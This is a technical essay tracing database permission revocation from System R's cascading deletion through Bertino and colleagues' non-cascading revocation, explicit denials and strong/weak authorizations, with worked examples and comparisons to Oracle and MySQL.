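# Non-cascading revocation and negative authorizations as alternatives to recursive deletion of grants

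## Recursive revocation in System R, 1976 to 1978

Revocation is the withdrawal of a permission granted earlier. If one administrator grants every permission, revoking one only requires deleting it from a list. If recipients can pass permissions on, other people may hold permissions that came from the revoked one, and the system needs a rule for those. The classical rule in databases deletes all of them that have no other source. Two alternatives appeared later. One revokes a user's permission but keeps the permissions that user gave to others, now in the revoker's name. The other deletes nothing and overrides the permission with an explicit denial. The same choice arises today for AI agents that start other agents and give them part of their own authority.

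The classical rule comes from System R, a relational database system that IBM's San Jose research laboratory was developing in the mid-1970s. System R stored its data in tables of rows and columns. *An Authorization Mechanism for a Relational Database System* (Griffiths and Wade, 1976) describes how users could share those tables and stop sharing them. In other systems of the time, a central database administrator or the creator of the data held the power to authorize access, and many of those systems relied on passwords, which outsiders can guess. System R had no such administrator. Whoever created a table became its owner, with every right on it, and nobody else had any rights until the owner shared it.

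### Grants, support and chains

An owner uses the GRANT command to share a table, specifying the rights and the recipients. The rights include reading, inserting, deleting and updating rows, and dropping the table. The right to update can cover all columns or only some. If the owner adds WITH GRANT OPTION, the recipients may grant the same rights to others, with or without the option.

The grant option attaches to each right separately. In one of Griffiths and Wade's examples, A owns a table of employees and gives B the rights to read and insert, both with the option. A also gives X the right to read with the option, and B then gives X both rights without the option. X can now read and insert but can pass on only the right to read, because X's right to insert came without the option.

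If grants were permanent, the authorization catalogue would need only two rows per user and table, one for the rights that the user may pass on and one for the rest. To support revocation, the catalogue must also record the time of each grant and the grantor's name, since grantors may withdraw only their own grants.

Bertino, Samarati and Jajodia (1997), in *An Extended Authorization Model for Relational Databases*, proposed both alternatives as additions to the System R model, and their notation is more convenient. They write a grant as a record with six parts: the subject who receives it, the privilege, the table, the time, the grantor, and a yes or no for the grant option. The record ⟨B, select, T, 20, A, yes⟩ means that at time 20 A gave B the right to read rows of table T ("select" is the database word for reading) and to pass that right on. The times can come from a clock or from any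 counter that only goes up. The owner's rights also have records, with the system as grantor and the table's creation as the time.

Three definitions build on this record:

- Grant *g* **supports** grant *h* if the subject of *g* is the grantor of *h*, both concern the same privilege on the same table, *g* carries the grant option, and *g* is earlier than *h*.
- A **chain** is a sequence of grants in which each supports the next and the opening one comes from the system, which means that it belongs to the owner.
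- The **connection rule** requires every grant in the catalogue to stand at the end of at least one chain.

Bertino and colleagues give a practical reason for the connection rule. Only the grantor of a permission can revoke it, so if the grantor lost all authority over the table, nobody could withdraw the grant.

Their running example has seven grants of the right to read T, all with the grant option, plus the record that makes A the owner.

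| Grant | Time | Supporting grants |
|---|---|---|
| System to A | 10 | none (A is the owner) |
| A to B | 20 | system to A |
| A to C | 30 | system to A |
| B to D | 40 | A to B |
| D to E | 50 | B to D |
| C to D | 60 | A to C |
| D to F | 70 | B to D, and C to D |
| E to G | 80 | D to E |

D received the permission from both B and C, so D's grant to F has two independent chains back to A. D's grant to E has only one, because C had not yet granted D the permission at time 50.

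### B revokes the permission from D

Suppose B now withdraws the permission from D. The system deletes B's grant to D, then D's grant to E, which had no other support, and then E's grant to G, which depended on D's grant to E. D's grant to F stays because C's grant to D at time 60 came before it and still supports it. The catalogue keeps the grants from A to B, A to C, C to D and D to F.

Bertino and colleagues express this with two sets. REV holds the grants the revoker made directly to the person losing the permission, here only B to D. CREV holds every grant whose chains all pass through a member of REV, here D to E and E to G. Cascading revocation removes both sets from the catalogue.

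Behind the procedure stands a criterion that Griffiths and Wade state for any history of grants. Let the grants on a table, in order of time, be $G_1, \dots, G_n$, and let someone then revoke $G_i$. The catalogue must end up exactly as it would have been after the shorter history

$$G_1, \dots, G_{i-1}, G_{i+1}, \dots, G_n$$

in which nobody ever made the revoked grant. Replaying the example without B's grant to D gives the result above. At time 50 D tries to give E a permission that D does not have, and the command fails. At time 80 E fails in the same way with G. By time 70, though, D has the permission from C, and the grant to F succeeds.

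The outcome is a little odd if B wanted to keep D from accessing table T. D can still read T because of C's grant, while E and G, with whom B may never have dealt, lose access. They lose it only because D made the grant to E at time 50. If D had made it at time 65, C's grant would have supported it and both E and G would have kept their access.

The criterion also applies only to the authorization catalogue. Griffiths and Wade explicitly leave aside the problem of authorized users who copy data to people without authorization, so revocation does not undo any copying E did beforehand. To avoid consulting the catalogue at every step, System R checks a user's rights on a table once per transaction (a group of commands that the system treats as one unit) and stores the result. A revocation that arrives after the check therefore has no effect until the transaction ends.

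### Why the system compares times

Griffiths and Wade reject a simpler rule, which would leave a user's onward grants alone as long as that user still holds the permission from somebody, because users can grant in circles. Suppose A grants a permission to X, X grants it to Y, Y grants it back to X at time 15, and X then grants it to Z. When A revokes X's permission, X still has the grant from Y, even though Y got the permission from X. Under the simpler rule, two colluding users could keep a revoked permission indefinitely by granting it to each other.

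The system could trace every path back to the owner to find out. The algorithm of 1976 gets by with comparing times:

1. Delete the revoked grant.
2. Find the earliest grant of the same permission, with grant option, that the affected user still holds. If there is none, use the present time.
3. Revoke every grant of that permission that the user made before then, and repeat the procedure for each recipient.

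In the circle, the earliest remaining grant to X dates from time 15. System R deletes X's grant to Y because it is older, but keeps X's grant to Z for the moment. Y no longer holds any grant, so System R also deletes Y's grant to X. X then holds none either, so the third pass deletes the grant to Z. In the main example, the earliest remaining grant to D is C's at time 60, so System R deletes D's grant to E, made at time 50, and keeps D's grant to F, made at time 70.

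The comparison runs separately for each right, so a single REVOKE command can remove part of a grant and leave the rest. In an example from Griffiths and Wade, user X receives read and insert rights from A at time 15, read and delete rights from B at time 20, and read and delete rights from C at time 30. At time 25, X grants all three rights to Y. When B revokes its entire grant to X at time 35, Y loses only the delete right. X still holds that right from C, but received it too late to support the grant to Y. A's grant was early enough to support Y's read and insert rights.

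If a grantor gives the same user the same permission twice, the 1976 system keeps only the earlier record. A 1978 correction allows the system to keep several such records, because keeping only the earlier one could prevent a user from exercising or passing on a permission they should have had.

Griffiths and Wade also had reservations about their rule. Whether F keeps the permission after B's revocation depends on a grant that C made, and B cannot look up what D received from others. In effect, B has lost control of the permission because of C's grant. Griffiths and Wade call this unattractive and offer labelled grants as a remedy. If B labels the grant to D, and D passes the permission to F under that label, then B's revocation removes F's grant whatever C has given D, unless D holds the same labelled grant from an independent source. This remedy makes deletion more thorough, while the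 later alternatives arose from a different kind of objection.

### The case against cascading deletion

In System R, a cascade can also delete views, which are saved queries that behave like tables, such as one showing the average salary in each department. A user who can read a table may define a view on it and, with the grant option, share that view with people who have no rights on the table. If the view's author loses every right on an underlying table, the system drops the view, all grants on it, and any views built on top of it. If the author keeps some rights, the system recalculates what the view allows. In the 1976 design, the procedures for revoking permissions and dropping views call each other until everything that depended on the lost permission is gone.

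Bertino and colleagues object that recursive revocation often removes far more permissions than anyone wanted. In many organizations, people hold permissions because of their tasks, which change. Suppose D is promoted out of the department and B properly revokes D's right to read T. E and G still do the same jobs and need the table, but they lose access too, and someone has to issue their grants again. Application programs that relied on the deleted grants also become invalid. Suspending D's permission for a week and then restoring it causes the same damage.

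Recursive revocation treats a revoked grant as if it had never happened. This makes sense when the grant was a mistake from the start, since D then should not have passed the permission to anyone, but a promotion does not make D's earlier decisions mistaken. Bertino and colleagues argue from scenarios like this one and do not count how often such cascades hurt a working organization. The size of the problem is therefore an open question, though its existence follows from the definition of the operation. They propose that a database offer both cascading revocation and a non-cascading kind, which restates the grants D made with B as grantor.

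Their other complaint is that deleting a grant does not ensure that a user stays out. Most database systems follow a closed policy, under which a user without a grant has no access. These systems cannot record that someone must be denied access, so any user with the grant option can give them access.

In the example, D still has the permission from C after B's revocation. If C revokes it too, D loses the permission, but A, B and C all still hold it with the grant option. Any of them can grant it to D again, perhaps by mistake or without knowing that the others had a reason to revoke it. Even as the owner, A cannot delete C's grant to D, because A did not make it. With the original seven grants in place, A could remove D's permission only by revoking the permission from both B and C, which deletes all seven grants from the catalogue. If A then restores the permission to B or C with the grant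 option, that user can grant it to D again.

Reassigning D's grants to B would not solve this, because it protects E and G but leaves D just as easy to readmit. Bertino and colleagues conclude that when several people administer the same table, the absence of a grant cannot reliably keep a particular user out. They therefore propose a denial, which is a record that D must not have the permission, whatever grants D holds or later receives.

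## Revoking a user and reassigning that user's grants, 1993 to 1997

Bertino and colleagues first presented their non-cascading revocation at a computer security conference in November 1993 and published the full version in 1997. A 1990 working draft of the SQL standard had already proposed something similar, but they thought the draft did not address the problems of implementing it. The main problem is what to do with the grants that the revoked user had made.

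Non-cascading revocation treats the revoker as the person who made the revoked user's grants. If B revokes a permission on a table from D, it acts as if B had never given D the permission, as System R's cascade does, but also as if B had made every grant that D made with it. The people D shared the table with therefore keep their access.

### The procedure

Let *x* be the revoker, *y* the user losing the permission, *p* the privilege and *t* the table. *AS* (authorization state) is the set of all grants in the catalogue. The system takes three steps.

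1. It collects the grants that *x* is revoking. This is the set REV from the cascading version. It usually has one member, but *x* may have given *y* the same permission more than once.
2. It copies every grant that a member of REV supports, with *x* in place of *y* as grantor. The recipient, the time and the grant option stay as they were. The copies form a set called SUP.
3. It adds the copies to the catalogue and runs the ordinary cascading revocation on the enlarged catalogue.

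In symbols, with $g \to h$ for "*g* supports *h*":

$$REV = \{\, g \in AS : subject(g) = y,\ priv(g) = p,\ table(g) = t,\ grantor(g) = x \,\}$$

$$SUP = \{\, \langle subject(h), p, t, time(h), x, option(h) \rangle : h \in AS,\ subject(h) \notin \{x, y\},\ g \to h \text{ for some } g \in REV \,\}$$

$$AS' = cascade(AS \cup SUP,\ \langle y, p, t, x \rangle)$$

The condition on *subject(h)* mainly excludes grants that *y* made back to *x*, since a copy would have *x* granting the permission to themselves.

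The operation ends with a cascade, but the copies are already in place by then. The cascade deletes *x*'s grant to *y*, along with the originals of the copied grants unless they have another source. It goes no further because each copy has the same date and grant option as its original, and so supports whatever the original supported. *x* must have held the grant option before giving *y* the permission, and *y* must have held the permission before passing it on, so *x*'s own right is older than every grant in SUP and supports the copies. On an ordinary table, therefore, nobody except *y* can lose access.

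The copies must keep their original dates, and later versions of reassignment had problems with these dates. Suppose E granted the permission to G at time 80, and B revokes D's permission at time 90. If the system dated the copies 90, E's grant to G would be older than E's only source for the permission, and the cascade would delete that grant.

### Both cases on the running example

In the example from the previous section, suppose B revokes D's permission without a cascade. REV then contains B's grant to D, which supports D's grants to E at time 50 and to F at time 70. SUP therefore contains two new records, a grant from B to E dated 50 and a grant from B to F dated 70. The cascade deletes B's grant to D and D's grant to E, which had no other support. D's grant to F survives because C's grant to D at time 60 still supports it, so F now has two grants. B's grant to E supports E's grant to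 G, so G keeps access.

Now suppose instead that C revokes D's permission, starting from the original seven grants. D's grant to F came after C's grant to D, so SUP contains a grant from C to F dated 70. D's grant to E came before C's grant, when D had the permission only from B, so the system leaves it in D's name.

The table lists the people from whom each user holds the permission.

| User | Originally | B revokes D, cascading | B revokes D, non-cascading | C revokes D, non-cascading |
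|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | B and C | C | C | B |
| E | D | nobody | B | D |
| F | D | D | B and D | C and D |
| G | E | nobody | E | E |

C's revocation cuts no one off, and a cascading one would not have either. The extra grant from C to F matters if B later revokes D's permission with a cascade. E and G then lose access, but F keeps it through C. If C's revocation had cascaded, F would have lost access too.

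In both cases D keeps access through the other grantor. If both grantors revoke without a cascade, in either order, D has no grants left, while E has one from B, F has one each from B and C, and G still has the one from E. Two cascading revocations would have cut off D, E, F and G.

The definition can also let a revoked user keep access. Suppose C never gave D the permission, and E granted it back to D at time 55. System R's cascade would delete this circle of grants, as it does with the colluding users that Griffiths and Wade worried about. Under non-cascading revocation, B becomes the grantor of E's permission, dated 50, which supports E's grant to D, so D keeps access. This fits the criterion, since E could have granted D the permission if B had granted it to E directly. But B cannot withdraw E's grant to D, and must either persuade E to do so or revoke E's permission as well. Reassignment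 therefore suits a user who is changing jobs better than one who may have arranged to keep access after being revoked.

### Why the system cannot just delete the middle grant

Deleting only B's grant to D would be simpler, and E, F and G would keep their access without any copying, but the catalogue would break the connection rule. D's grant to E dates from time 50, and D's only remaining permission dates from time 60, so no chain would connect that grant, or E's grant to G, to the owner.

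At first this does little harm, because D still has the grant option from C and can withdraw E's permission. But if C then deletes its grant to D in the same way, D's grants to E and F stay in the catalogue with D as grantor. D cannot revoke them, because in this model revoking a permission also requires the grant option. Nor can A, B or C, who did not make them. Even A, who owns the table, could remove them only by dropping the table or by giving D the grant option again and asking D, whom B and C have just removed, to withdraw them.

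Reassignment avoids this by putting each of these grants in the name of a user who still has authority over the table. After a non-cascading revocation, the grant to E is in B's name instead of D's, so B can withdraw E's permission at any time and D no longer can.

### Revocations in Oracle and MySQL that leave later grants alone

Widely used databases do have revocations that leave later grants in place, without reassigning them. Oracle's database distinguishes object privileges, such as reading a particular table, from system privileges, such as creating tables. In an example from Oracle's *Configuring Privilege and Role Authorization*, a security administrator grants the user jfee the right to create tables, with the ADMIN option, which lets jfee grant that right to others. After jfee creates a table and grants the same right to tsmith, who also creates one, the administrator revokes jfee's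 right. Both tables remain, and tsmith can still create tables.

Revoking an object privilege in Oracle does cascade, and the catalogue view DBA_TAB_PRIVS lists the grantor and recipient of each such privilege. The example with jfee shows no such record for the system privilege, and it does not show the administrator replacing jfee as tsmith's grantor.

MySQL, another relational database, goes further and removes a privilege only when someone revokes it explicitly or deletes the account that holds it. Its manual lists this among the biggest differences between its GRANT command and that of standard SQL, where revoking a privilege also revokes the privileges that depended on it. In the running example, E, F and G would keep their access whatever happened to D.

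According to MySQL's *Grant Tables*, the table for privileges on whole tables has columns for the grantor and the time, which the server fills in but does not use. The tables for privileges on columns, on databases and on the whole server have no grantor column, so at most levels MySQL could not identify which grants came from D even if an administrator wanted a cascade.

The leftover grants do not become irrevocable, because MySQL does not reserve revocation for the original grantor. According to Oracle's *MySQL 9.7 Reference Manual Including MySQL NDB Cluster 9.7*, to revoke a privilege, a user needs both that privilege and the grant option. In the example, A, B or C could withdraw E's permission, although D granted it. B could also take the permission away from D completely, despite C's grant. The problem of irrevocable grants thus comes from combining two rules, one that keeps later grants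 and one that lets only their grantor withdraw them. Bertino and colleagues keep the second rule but name a different grantor. MySQL drops the second rule, so administrators can undo each other's decisions.

Reassignment did not become part of the SQL standard's revoke command, despite the 1990 draft. O'Reilly's *REVOKE Statement*, a command reference entry, gives the syntax of the 2003 standard. That syntax offers a choice between CASCADE, which deletes the dependent grants, and RESTRICT, which makes the command fail if there are any.

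### Views that the revoker cannot take over

On ordinary tables, reassignment protects everyone except the user losing the permission, but with views it sometimes fails to do so. The system, rather than another user, gives a view's author the right to read it. It derives this right from the author's rights on the tables and views that the query uses directly, and dates it from the view's definition. To share the view with others, the author needs the grant option on all of those tables and views.

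Granting access to a view amounts to granting access to part of a table, so Bertino and colleagues want the revoker to take over these grants as well. To do so, the revoker needs the right to read the view, with the grant option. The system derives this right, dates it to when the view was defined, and makes the revoker a co-owner of the view. Without co-ownership, the view's creator could drop the view and wipe out the revoker's new rights. The system drops a co-owned view only once every owner has asked it to.

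In one example, A owns table T1 and has given B the right to read it with the grant option. B also has rights on a second table, T2, but A has no rights on T2. B defines four views between times 40 and 70, grants C the right to read V4 at time 80, and grants D the right to read V2 at time 90. A then revokes B's right on T1 without a cascade, and B can no longer read any of the four views.

| View | Defined on | B shared it with | Result |
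|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | T1 | nobody | A receives no rights, because there is no grant to take over |
| V2 | T1 and T2 | D | A cannot take over the grant, and D loses access |
| V3 | T1 | nobody | A becomes co-owner, because V4 is built on it |
| V4 | V3 | C | A becomes co-owner and grantor, and C keeps access |

Bertino and colleagues explain that A cannot take over V2, but their list of deleted grants omits the grant to D. Their definition requires deleting that grant, because one of the two tables behind V2 no longer has a chain leading to it.

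A cannot fix this by acquiring rights on T2 shortly before the revocation. A takes over the view as if A had defined it at time 50, when B did, so A's rights would have to be older than the view. A denial against A on T1 or T2 at that time would also have prevented the takeover. D can regain access only if someone with rights on both tables defines a new view and shares it. D has done nothing wrong and may still need the data, so this is the same kind of disruption that non-cascading revocation was supposed to prevent.

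### Groups

Reassignment is easier to apply to groups. In 1982, Wilms and Lindsay extended System R so that all members of a group could use a permission granted to the group. When a member passed the permission on, their system could add another record linking the group's grant to that member. Bertino and colleagues found these linking records inadequate for non-cascading revocation and for denials. They dropped the records and changed the definition of support so that a grant to a group could support grants made by its members.

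When a group member makes a grant, the system records that member, not the group, as the grantor. Other members therefore cannot revoke the grant, and the system can withdraw it if that member leaves the group. When the system compares dates, it treats a member as holding the group's permission from the time the group received it or the time the member joined, whichever is later. If a group receives a permission at time 70, a member who joined at time 25 holds it from time 70, and one who joins at time 80 holds it from time 80.

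Suppose the owner of a table gives a group permission to read it, with the grant option. One member, who has no other source for the permission, passes it to a colleague. A second member, who also has a personal grant from the owner, passes it to another colleague. The owner then revokes the group's permission. With a cascade, the first colleague loses access, but the second keeps it because the second member still has the personal grant. Without a cascade, the first member loses access, but the owner becomes a grantor to both colleagues. The first colleague therefore keeps access, and the second now holds two grants, one from the second member and one from the owner.

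### A grantor who never made the grant

After B's non-cascading revocation, the catalogue records that B gave E the right to read T at time 50. D made that decision, and B may never have heard of E. Anyone investigating a leak from T would find B's name on E's permission, with the date of D's grant.

Repeated revocations make this worse. If A now revokes B's permission without a cascade, A becomes the grantor of E's permission, which is still dated 50. Nothing in the catalogue then links that permission to B or D.

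Bertino and colleagues raise this problem and suggest two remedies. The system could notify the revoker of the grants that will appear in the revoker's name, or it could log who originally entered each grant. A notification gives B a chance to look at D's grants and withdraw the unsuitable ones, which matters if B is revoking D's permission because D shared the table carelessly. It does not preserve D's name for someone who investigates a year later. A log would preserve it, even after several reassignments, but B could still take over a bad grant without noticing. In 1997 the log was still a subject of further research for Bertino and colleagues.

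As with reassignment, a grant in Oracle's database can name a grantor who did not issue it. A user with the system privilege GRANT ANY OBJECT PRIVILEGE can grant access to other people's tables on the owner's behalf, and Oracle records the owner as the grantor. That user acts in the owner's name from the start, whereas reassignment changes the name on a grant that someone else made earlier, possibly for reasons the new grantor would reject.

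### The prototype

Bertino and colleagues also implemented their model in a prototype that simulated the authorization catalogue of a commercial relational database and added two columns to it. One column records whether an entry is a grant or a denial, and the other records whether a denial is currently blocking the entry. Both columns are for denials, and reassignment needs no new column, but neither column preserves the original grantor's name. A separate table lists all direct and indirect memberships of each group, so the system does not have to work them out each time.

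One purpose of the prototype was to measure performance and find efficient ways to check access, but the 1997 paper reports no measurements. The prototype is evidence that the model fits the catalogue of an existing database with few changes, but it remained unknown how long a non-cascading revocation would take with many thousands of grants. Bertino and colleagues were also developing tools to help administrators manage permissions, because they expected richer authorization models to be harder to handle.

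## Explicit denials that block grants, 1989 to 1999

The US Department of Defense required explicit denials, the other alternative to deleting grants, before Bertino and colleagues wrote about them. Under its evaluation criteria for secure computer systems, users of systems in class B3, one of the higher classes, or above had to be able to specify who could access an object and who could not.

Lunt (1991), in *Discretionary Security for Object-Oriented Database Systems*, points out that an explicit denial differs from a lack of permission, and that the permission and denial lists can contradict each other. A user may be on both lists, or may be on the permission list while a group they belong to is on the denial list. The criteria did not settle such cases, so every system with denials needed its own rule.

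### How earlier systems settled conflicts

In the Andrew File System, a distributed file system whose security design was published in 1989, denials always overrode grants. Users had their own rights and those of their groups, but a single denial to the user or any of their groups was enough to refuse access. Only a file's owner could grant or deny access to it, so the system did not have to handle grants made by a denied user.

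SeaView, a secure database project at the research institute SRI, expressed a denial as an access mode called "null". A user with null on a table could not access it, even if another grant allowed it. However, records about a user took precedence over records about that user's groups, so a personal grant overrode a null on the group. Null also covered every kind of access, so nobody could let a user read a table while denying that user the right to insert rows.

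ORION, an object-oriented database, gave permissions only to groups of users. If one of a user's groups had a grant that no other record overrode, the user got access, even if another of their groups had a denial. ORION also required a grant or a denial for every possible access. Bertino and colleagues objected that users might have to write denials for everything they did not want to allow.

Lunt explains that if the more specific record takes precedence, as in SeaView and the older operating system Multics, denials are mostly a convenience. They let an administrator give a group access and exclude one member without listing everyone else. If denials take precedence, they are much stronger, because a later grant from another user does not restore access. Bertino and colleagues chose this rule as the safest way to handle contradictory records.

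Fail-safe defaults, a design principle from 1975, gave a general reason to distrust denials. It holds that access should depend on permission rather than exclusion. A legitimate user locked out by a forgotten grant will probably complain, whereas a forgotten denial lets in someone who should have been excluded, and ordinary use of the system does not reveal the mistake.

This objection applies only partly to the 1997 model, which adds denials to a closed policy, so users without a grant have no access even without a denial. It still applies to a user such as D, who has a grant from C that only a denial blocks, because D gains access whenever the denial is missing or fails to arrive.

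### The denial record

Bertino and colleagues add one field to the six-part record of a grant, which holds a plus for a grant and a minus for a denial. If B denies D the right to read table T at time 80, the system adds the record ⟨D, select, −, T, 80, B, no⟩ to the catalogue. The last field, for the grant option, is always "no" in a denial.

B needs the same authority to deny a permission as to grant it, namely an earlier grant with the grant option. A grant can therefore support a denial, and every denial, like every grant, must be at the end of a chain that starts with the owner. A denial cannot support a grant or another denial.

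The denial stops D from reading T and from granting or revoking the right to read it. B cannot let D read T while denying D the right to share it.

If D already has grants when B's denial arrives, Bertino and colleagues' model keeps both and gives the denial priority. The system doesn't delete the grants because some may come from C, and only C can revoke those in this model. Rejecting the denial would stop B from using an authority that B has.

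A grant is called blocked if the catalogue contains a denial for the same user, privilege and table. A blocked grant stays in the catalogue, but its holder cannot use it. Nobody can block the owner's own rights.

Each blocked grant has a blocking time, which is the later of two dates, that of the grant itself and that of the earliest denial that applies to it:

$$bt(g) = \max\big(time(g),\ \min\{\, time(n) : n \text{ is a denial that blocks } g \,\}\big)$$

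If C gave D the permission at time 60 and B denied it to D at time 80, C's grant is blocked from time 80. If C makes another grant to D at time 90, that grant is blocked from time 90, so D cannot use it while the denial lasts.

The blocking time determines which of D's own grants are valid. If *g* is blocked and supports *h*, the model requires

$$bt(g) > time(h)$$

A blocked grant still supports what D granted before the block, but D cannot make new grants. The catalogue is consistent only if it satisfies both this condition and the connection rule.

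The prototype marks all the affected grants when someone enters a denial, so to check a request it only has to look for an unmarked grant. One mark is enough for a grant to a single user, but a grant to a group may be blocked for one member and usable by the others, so the system must also record which members the mark applies to.

### B denies D

The example in the 1997 paper continues from B's cascading revocation of D's permission, which left the grants from A to B, A to C, C to D and D to F.

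At time 80, B denies D the right to read T. B can do this because A's grant to B carries the grant option, although B no longer has any grant to D to revoke. The denial blocks C's grant to D, so D can no longer read T. F can still read T because D's grant to F dates from time 70, before the block.

B has now blocked D's access, which revocation could not do, without asking C or deleting C's grant. If A, or C again, grants D the permission by mistake, the system records the grant but D still has no access. If B later withdraws the denial, C's grant becomes usable again, and the catalogue is exactly as it was before time 80.

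This denial is local because it stops D but not the people D authorized. Bertino and colleagues considered blocking D's grants too, but thought this would often be undesirable. If B also wants to keep F out, B can issue a separate denial to F. Later researchers designed denials that also stop later recipients.

Whether a local denial is appropriate depends on why B wants to block D. If D has moved to another department, F should keep access, but if D has been leaking data, F may be an accomplice. F also has the grant option, and because F's grant is not blocked, F can keep sharing the table with new people. B would have to find them and deny each one separately.

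### Who can still withdraw or deny a permission

D cannot withdraw F's permission while the denial lasts, even though D is the grantor. B cannot withdraw it either, because B did not make the grant. This resembles the irrevocable grants that reassignment was meant to prevent, but F's permission can still be removed in other ways. F's grant disappears if A revokes C's permission with a cascade, or if C revokes D's with a cascade. If C revokes D's permission without a cascade, C becomes F's grantor and can withdraw the grant directly. D can also withdraw it once B has lifted the denial.

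These routes exist because nobody can block the owner. Every chain starts with A, so A can always remove a branch, although this may affect other users. For example, to cut off F, A would have to revoke C's permission, even though C may have done nothing wrong.

Anyone with the grant option can deny the permission to anyone except the owner. In the example, F, who has the grant option from D, could deny B the right to read T at time 85, even though B is closer to the owner. B would lose access, and with it the authority to grant, revoke or deny the permission. B could not then deny F the permission in return, because a blocked grant cannot support a later denial, so the first of two administrators to deny the other prevails.

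A cannot delete F's denial, because only the user who issued a denial can revoke it, and granting B the permission again would not help. A would have to persuade F to lift the denial or revoke C's permission with a cascade, which removes C's grant to D, D's grant to F and then F's denial. The owner can always remove the denial with a cascade, but C would lose access.

Bertino and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their rule may be too permissive. They suggest a separate privilege for issuing denials, so that the owner could let someone share a table without letting them exclude others. They do not develop this idea in the 1997 model, but it would stop F from denying B if A withheld the privilege from everyone else.

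### When the issuer of a denial loses the permission

A denial depends on a supporting grant, so a cascading revocation can delete it too. For example, B's denial of D depends on A's grant to B. If A revokes that grant with a cascade, the system deletes the denial and everything else that depended on the grant, and C's grant to D becomes usable again.

A may not know that this will happen. Suppose B has changed jobs and A is only removing permissions that B no longer needs. D can then read T again, although nobody decided to readmit D and the reason for excluding D may still apply. Revoking a permission can only reduce access in a system with grants alone, but in a system with denials it can also restore another person's access.

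The non-cascading revocation of the 1997 model avoids this. It copies all the records that the revoked grant supports, including, in its full definition, their plus or minus signs. If A revokes B's permission without a cascade, the denial of D therefore remains in force, still dated 80 but with A as its issuer. Bertino and colleagues do not discuss this case, but it follows from their definition. Administrators therefore have another reason to use reassignment when a colleague leaves, because it preserves the colleague's denials as well as their grants.

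A could also issue a second denial to D. A's authority comes from the system and no other user can revoke it, so A's denial would remain if B's disappeared. This helps only if A knows about B's denial and agrees with it.

Database vendors had a cruder way to handle departing administrators. Lunt reports that vendors of systems with cascading revocation advised customers to let all database administrators log in under one shared name, because revoking one administrator's permissions could have far-reaching effects. This would also protect denials, since the shared account would remain when an administrator left, but it would be impossible to tell who had issued a denial or hold that person accountable.

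### What denials are useful for

Bertino and colleagues expected denials to make mistakes easier to correct, as well as to keep people out. If B denies D by mistake, B only has to withdraw the denial, because the grants to D are still in the catalogue with their original dates and grantors. However, any grants that D tried to make in the meantime failed, and D has to make them again.

The same property lets B suspend a permission. B might deny D access during a one-week investigation and then lift the denial. In the meantime, E, F and G can keep working, and the system does not delete the views D has defined on the table.

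Bertino and colleagues wrote that they knew of no existing mechanism that could suspend permissions in this way. That seems a little too strong given their own description of SeaView. In SeaView, too, a user with the null mode could keep another authorization without being able to use it, so an administrator could presumably give the user null and remove it later. Their model adds a precise account of how suspension affects the grants that the suspended user has already made.

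Denials also make exceptions easier to express. Suppose everyone in a department of 200 except one person should be able to read a table. With grants alone, an administrator has to issue 199 grants or maintain a second group that leaves this person out. If denials are available, the administrator can grant access to the department's group and deny it to that person. New employees then get access automatically when they join the group.

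These arguments are convincing for the cases described, but they come from examples. The 1997 paper does not report how often administrators needed to suspend people, or whether they struggled to understand why someone with a valid grant could not use it.

### Denials on views

In the 1997 model, users can deny access to ordinary tables but not to views. A denial on a table also applies to every view built on it, directly or through other views. If D is denied read access to T, D cannot read a view of T, even if someone else created the view and gave D access to it.

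Denials on views would be difficult to enforce because views can overlap. In 1999 the same researchers published *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism for Relational Data Management Systems*, which keeps the restriction and illustrates it with a table of project funding. One view shows the software projects and another shows the private projects. An administrator who wants a user named Matt to see software projects but not private ones might grant him the first view and deny him the second.

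Some software projects are private. When Matt opens the first view, the system would have to remove the rows that also belong to the second, which means comparing the conditions in the two queries. In general, it would have to check every view that shares a table with the one Matt opens. The researchers considered this impractical. They suggested defining a third view, containing only the software projects that are not private, and granting Matt access to that.

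This works for known exceptions, but it does not replace a denial. If someone else later grants Matt a view of the private projects, the third view does not stop him from reading them. Only a denial on the whole table would stop him, and it would also block the view that Matt is supposed to see.

### Denials for groups

A denial to a group applies to all its members, including those who belong to it through a smaller group. It may therefore block a permission that a member received personally or through another group. The date a denial takes effect can differ between members. If the owner denies a group at time 50 and someone joins it at time 90, that person's permissions are blocked from time 90, and the grants they made before then remain valid.

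Whoever manages a group that is denied a permission can block a user without issuing a new denial. Adding the user to the group suspends their permission, and removing them restores it unless another denial applies.

Denials always override grants in the 1997 model, so it allows exceptions to grants but not to denials. If an administrator denies all consultants access to a table, a personal grant cannot let one of them read it. The administrator has to remove that consultant from the group or replace the group denial with individual ones.

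### Strong and weak authorizations, 1999

To allow exceptions in both directions, *A Flexible Authorization Mechanism for Relational Data Management Systems* follows ORION in making every grant or denial either strong or weak. Strong ones allow no exceptions, while other records can override weak ones. A grant and a denial of the same permission on an ordinary table now lead to one of four results.

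| Grant | Denial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Weak | The user has access |
| Weak | Strong | The user has no access |
| Weak | Weak | The record for the more specific user or group wins; if neither is more specific, the user has no access |
| Strong | Strong | The system rejects whichever command would create the conflict |

The last rule also applies to changes in group membership. If one group has a strong grant and another a strong denial, the system does not allow the same person to be in both.

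Suppose Luke has a table of evaluations of his company's consultants. Researchers may read it, but consultants other than Matt may not. Luke gives the researchers a grant, the consultants a weak denial, and Matt his own grant. Matt can read the table because his grant is more specific than the denial to his group. In the 1997 model, that denial would have prevented him from reading it.

Tim is both a researcher and a consultant. If the researchers' grant is strong, Tim can read the table. If it is weak, neither record is more specific, because neither group contains the other. The system then refuses access by default, but Luke can resolve the conflict by adding a grant or a denial for Tim. The 1999 design includes algorithms that report such conflicts when someone adds or removes a weak record, because few administrators could find them all by looking through the groups.

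Exceptions can also have exceptions. An administrator can give all software developers access, deny it to the consultants among them, and give it back to one team of consultants. Similarly, a user with a weak denial on a table and a weak grant on a view of it can read the view but not the table. A strong denial on the table still applies to its views.

The distinction gives owners more control over the people they delegate to. A can limit B and C to weak grants and denials. A's own strong grants and denials then override any conflicting ones from B or C. This largely solves the problem of administrators who can exclude anyone, as long as A does not let them issue strong denials.

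As in 1997, the system keeps the grants that a denial overrides, and they become valid again if someone revokes the denial. But a denial now suspends a user only if it takes precedence over the user's grants, so a weak denial does not suspend a user who has a strong grant.

The more serious difficulty concerns users who administer permissions. The 1997 model attaches the right to administer a permission to the grant itself, so a denial suspends both. The 1999 model records administrative rights separately, and denials cannot override them. The researchers chose this because they thought that if a grantor's authority were overridden, it would be inconsistent to leave that user's grants in force and too complicated to suspend them as well.

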